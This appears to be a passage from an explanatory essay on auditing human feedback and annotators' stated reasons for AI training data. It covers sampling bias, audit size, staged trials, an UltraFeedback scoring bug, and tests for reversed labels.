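The way engineers choose which reports to audit can bias their estimates. In the braking example, drivers blame speed in 50% of the cases caused by a hidden cue. Suppose the engineers audit 50 reports that say "speed" and 50 that say "pedestrian". They will find about 23 hidden-cue cases in the first group and 44 in the second, and may conclude that drivers blame speed in only 34% of such cases. This estimate is too low because "speed" reports made up 66% of the original data but only half of the audit. The engineers can avoid this bias by choosing interventions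 at random, or correct it by weighting each report to reflect how common its type is in the original data.

A small audit can also make the final result very inaccurate. If a random sample contains 25 hidden-cue cases, the estimated share of drivers who blame speed in such cases has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Even if the rest of the table were exactly right, an error of that size would change the corrected estimate of the share of interventions caused by speed from the true 40% to 20% or 52%, depending on the error's direction. With 100 hidden-cue cases, the standard error would be 5 points, and an error of that size would give 31% or 47%. Since hidden cues cause 60% of the interventions in this example, finding 100 such cases would require auditing about 170 interventions.

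Engineers may have to stage rare causes, since a cause behind 2% of interventions would appear only three or four times in such an audit. For example, they could play the sound of children on a random half of approaches on a closed track. If drivers brake on 90% of approaches with the sound and 5% without it, then at least 85 of every 90 stops with the sound would not have happened otherwise. The engineers would then know what caused nearly all of those stops, but they wouldn't if the sound raised the rate only from 50% to 55%. However, drivers are probably also more likely to notice a cause this strong, so a table built from such trials may make their reasons look more accurate than they are for subtler causes.

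The table will go out of date when the menu changes or new overseers arrive, and engineers will need to repeat at least part of the audit. Audits can still be worthwhile because serious errors in training data may otherwise go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of rated AI answers. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples.

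### What people have tried on feedback to AI

Researchers have checked human feedback to AI with methods such as Wu's secret swaps, Ghafouri and colleagues' repeated questions and the HelpSteer projects' filtering by verdict. These methods test memory, consistency and agreement, but none shows whether a stated reason caused a choice.

Wu also tried statistical tests for reversed labels, which compare the scores reward models give to the same answers. The tests detected the damage even when only 10% of the labels were reversed. But they require either several trained models or a set of labels known to be clean, which developers seldom have. They also detect only wrong choices, so they would miss a false reason attached to a correct choice.

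Researchers have already used matched observers to study choices of homes and films. As ways to collect or check overseers' reasons, the replay test, the "I don't know" option, free recall before a menu and the audited error table are best regarded as proposals. Companies may have tried some of them in their own labelling tools without publishing the results.

Wu proposes three further remedies without testing them: measuring how well annotators' confidence matches their accuracy, repeating comparisons to check for consistency, and having annotators state their criteria before they choose. The first has some indirect support. In Strandberg and colleagues' second experiment, people had given an average confidence rating of 77 out of 100 to the answers they later corrected, and 58 to those they let stand. Stating criteria first is riskier because it resembles what Wilson and Schooler asked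 of the jam tasters. Annotators may choose "accuracy" and "length" because they are easy to name, then overlook a patronizing tone that would otherwise have put them off an answer. Developers could test for this by having a random half of annotators state their criteria first, then checking which half's choices better predict the answers people are still satisfied with a few weeks later.
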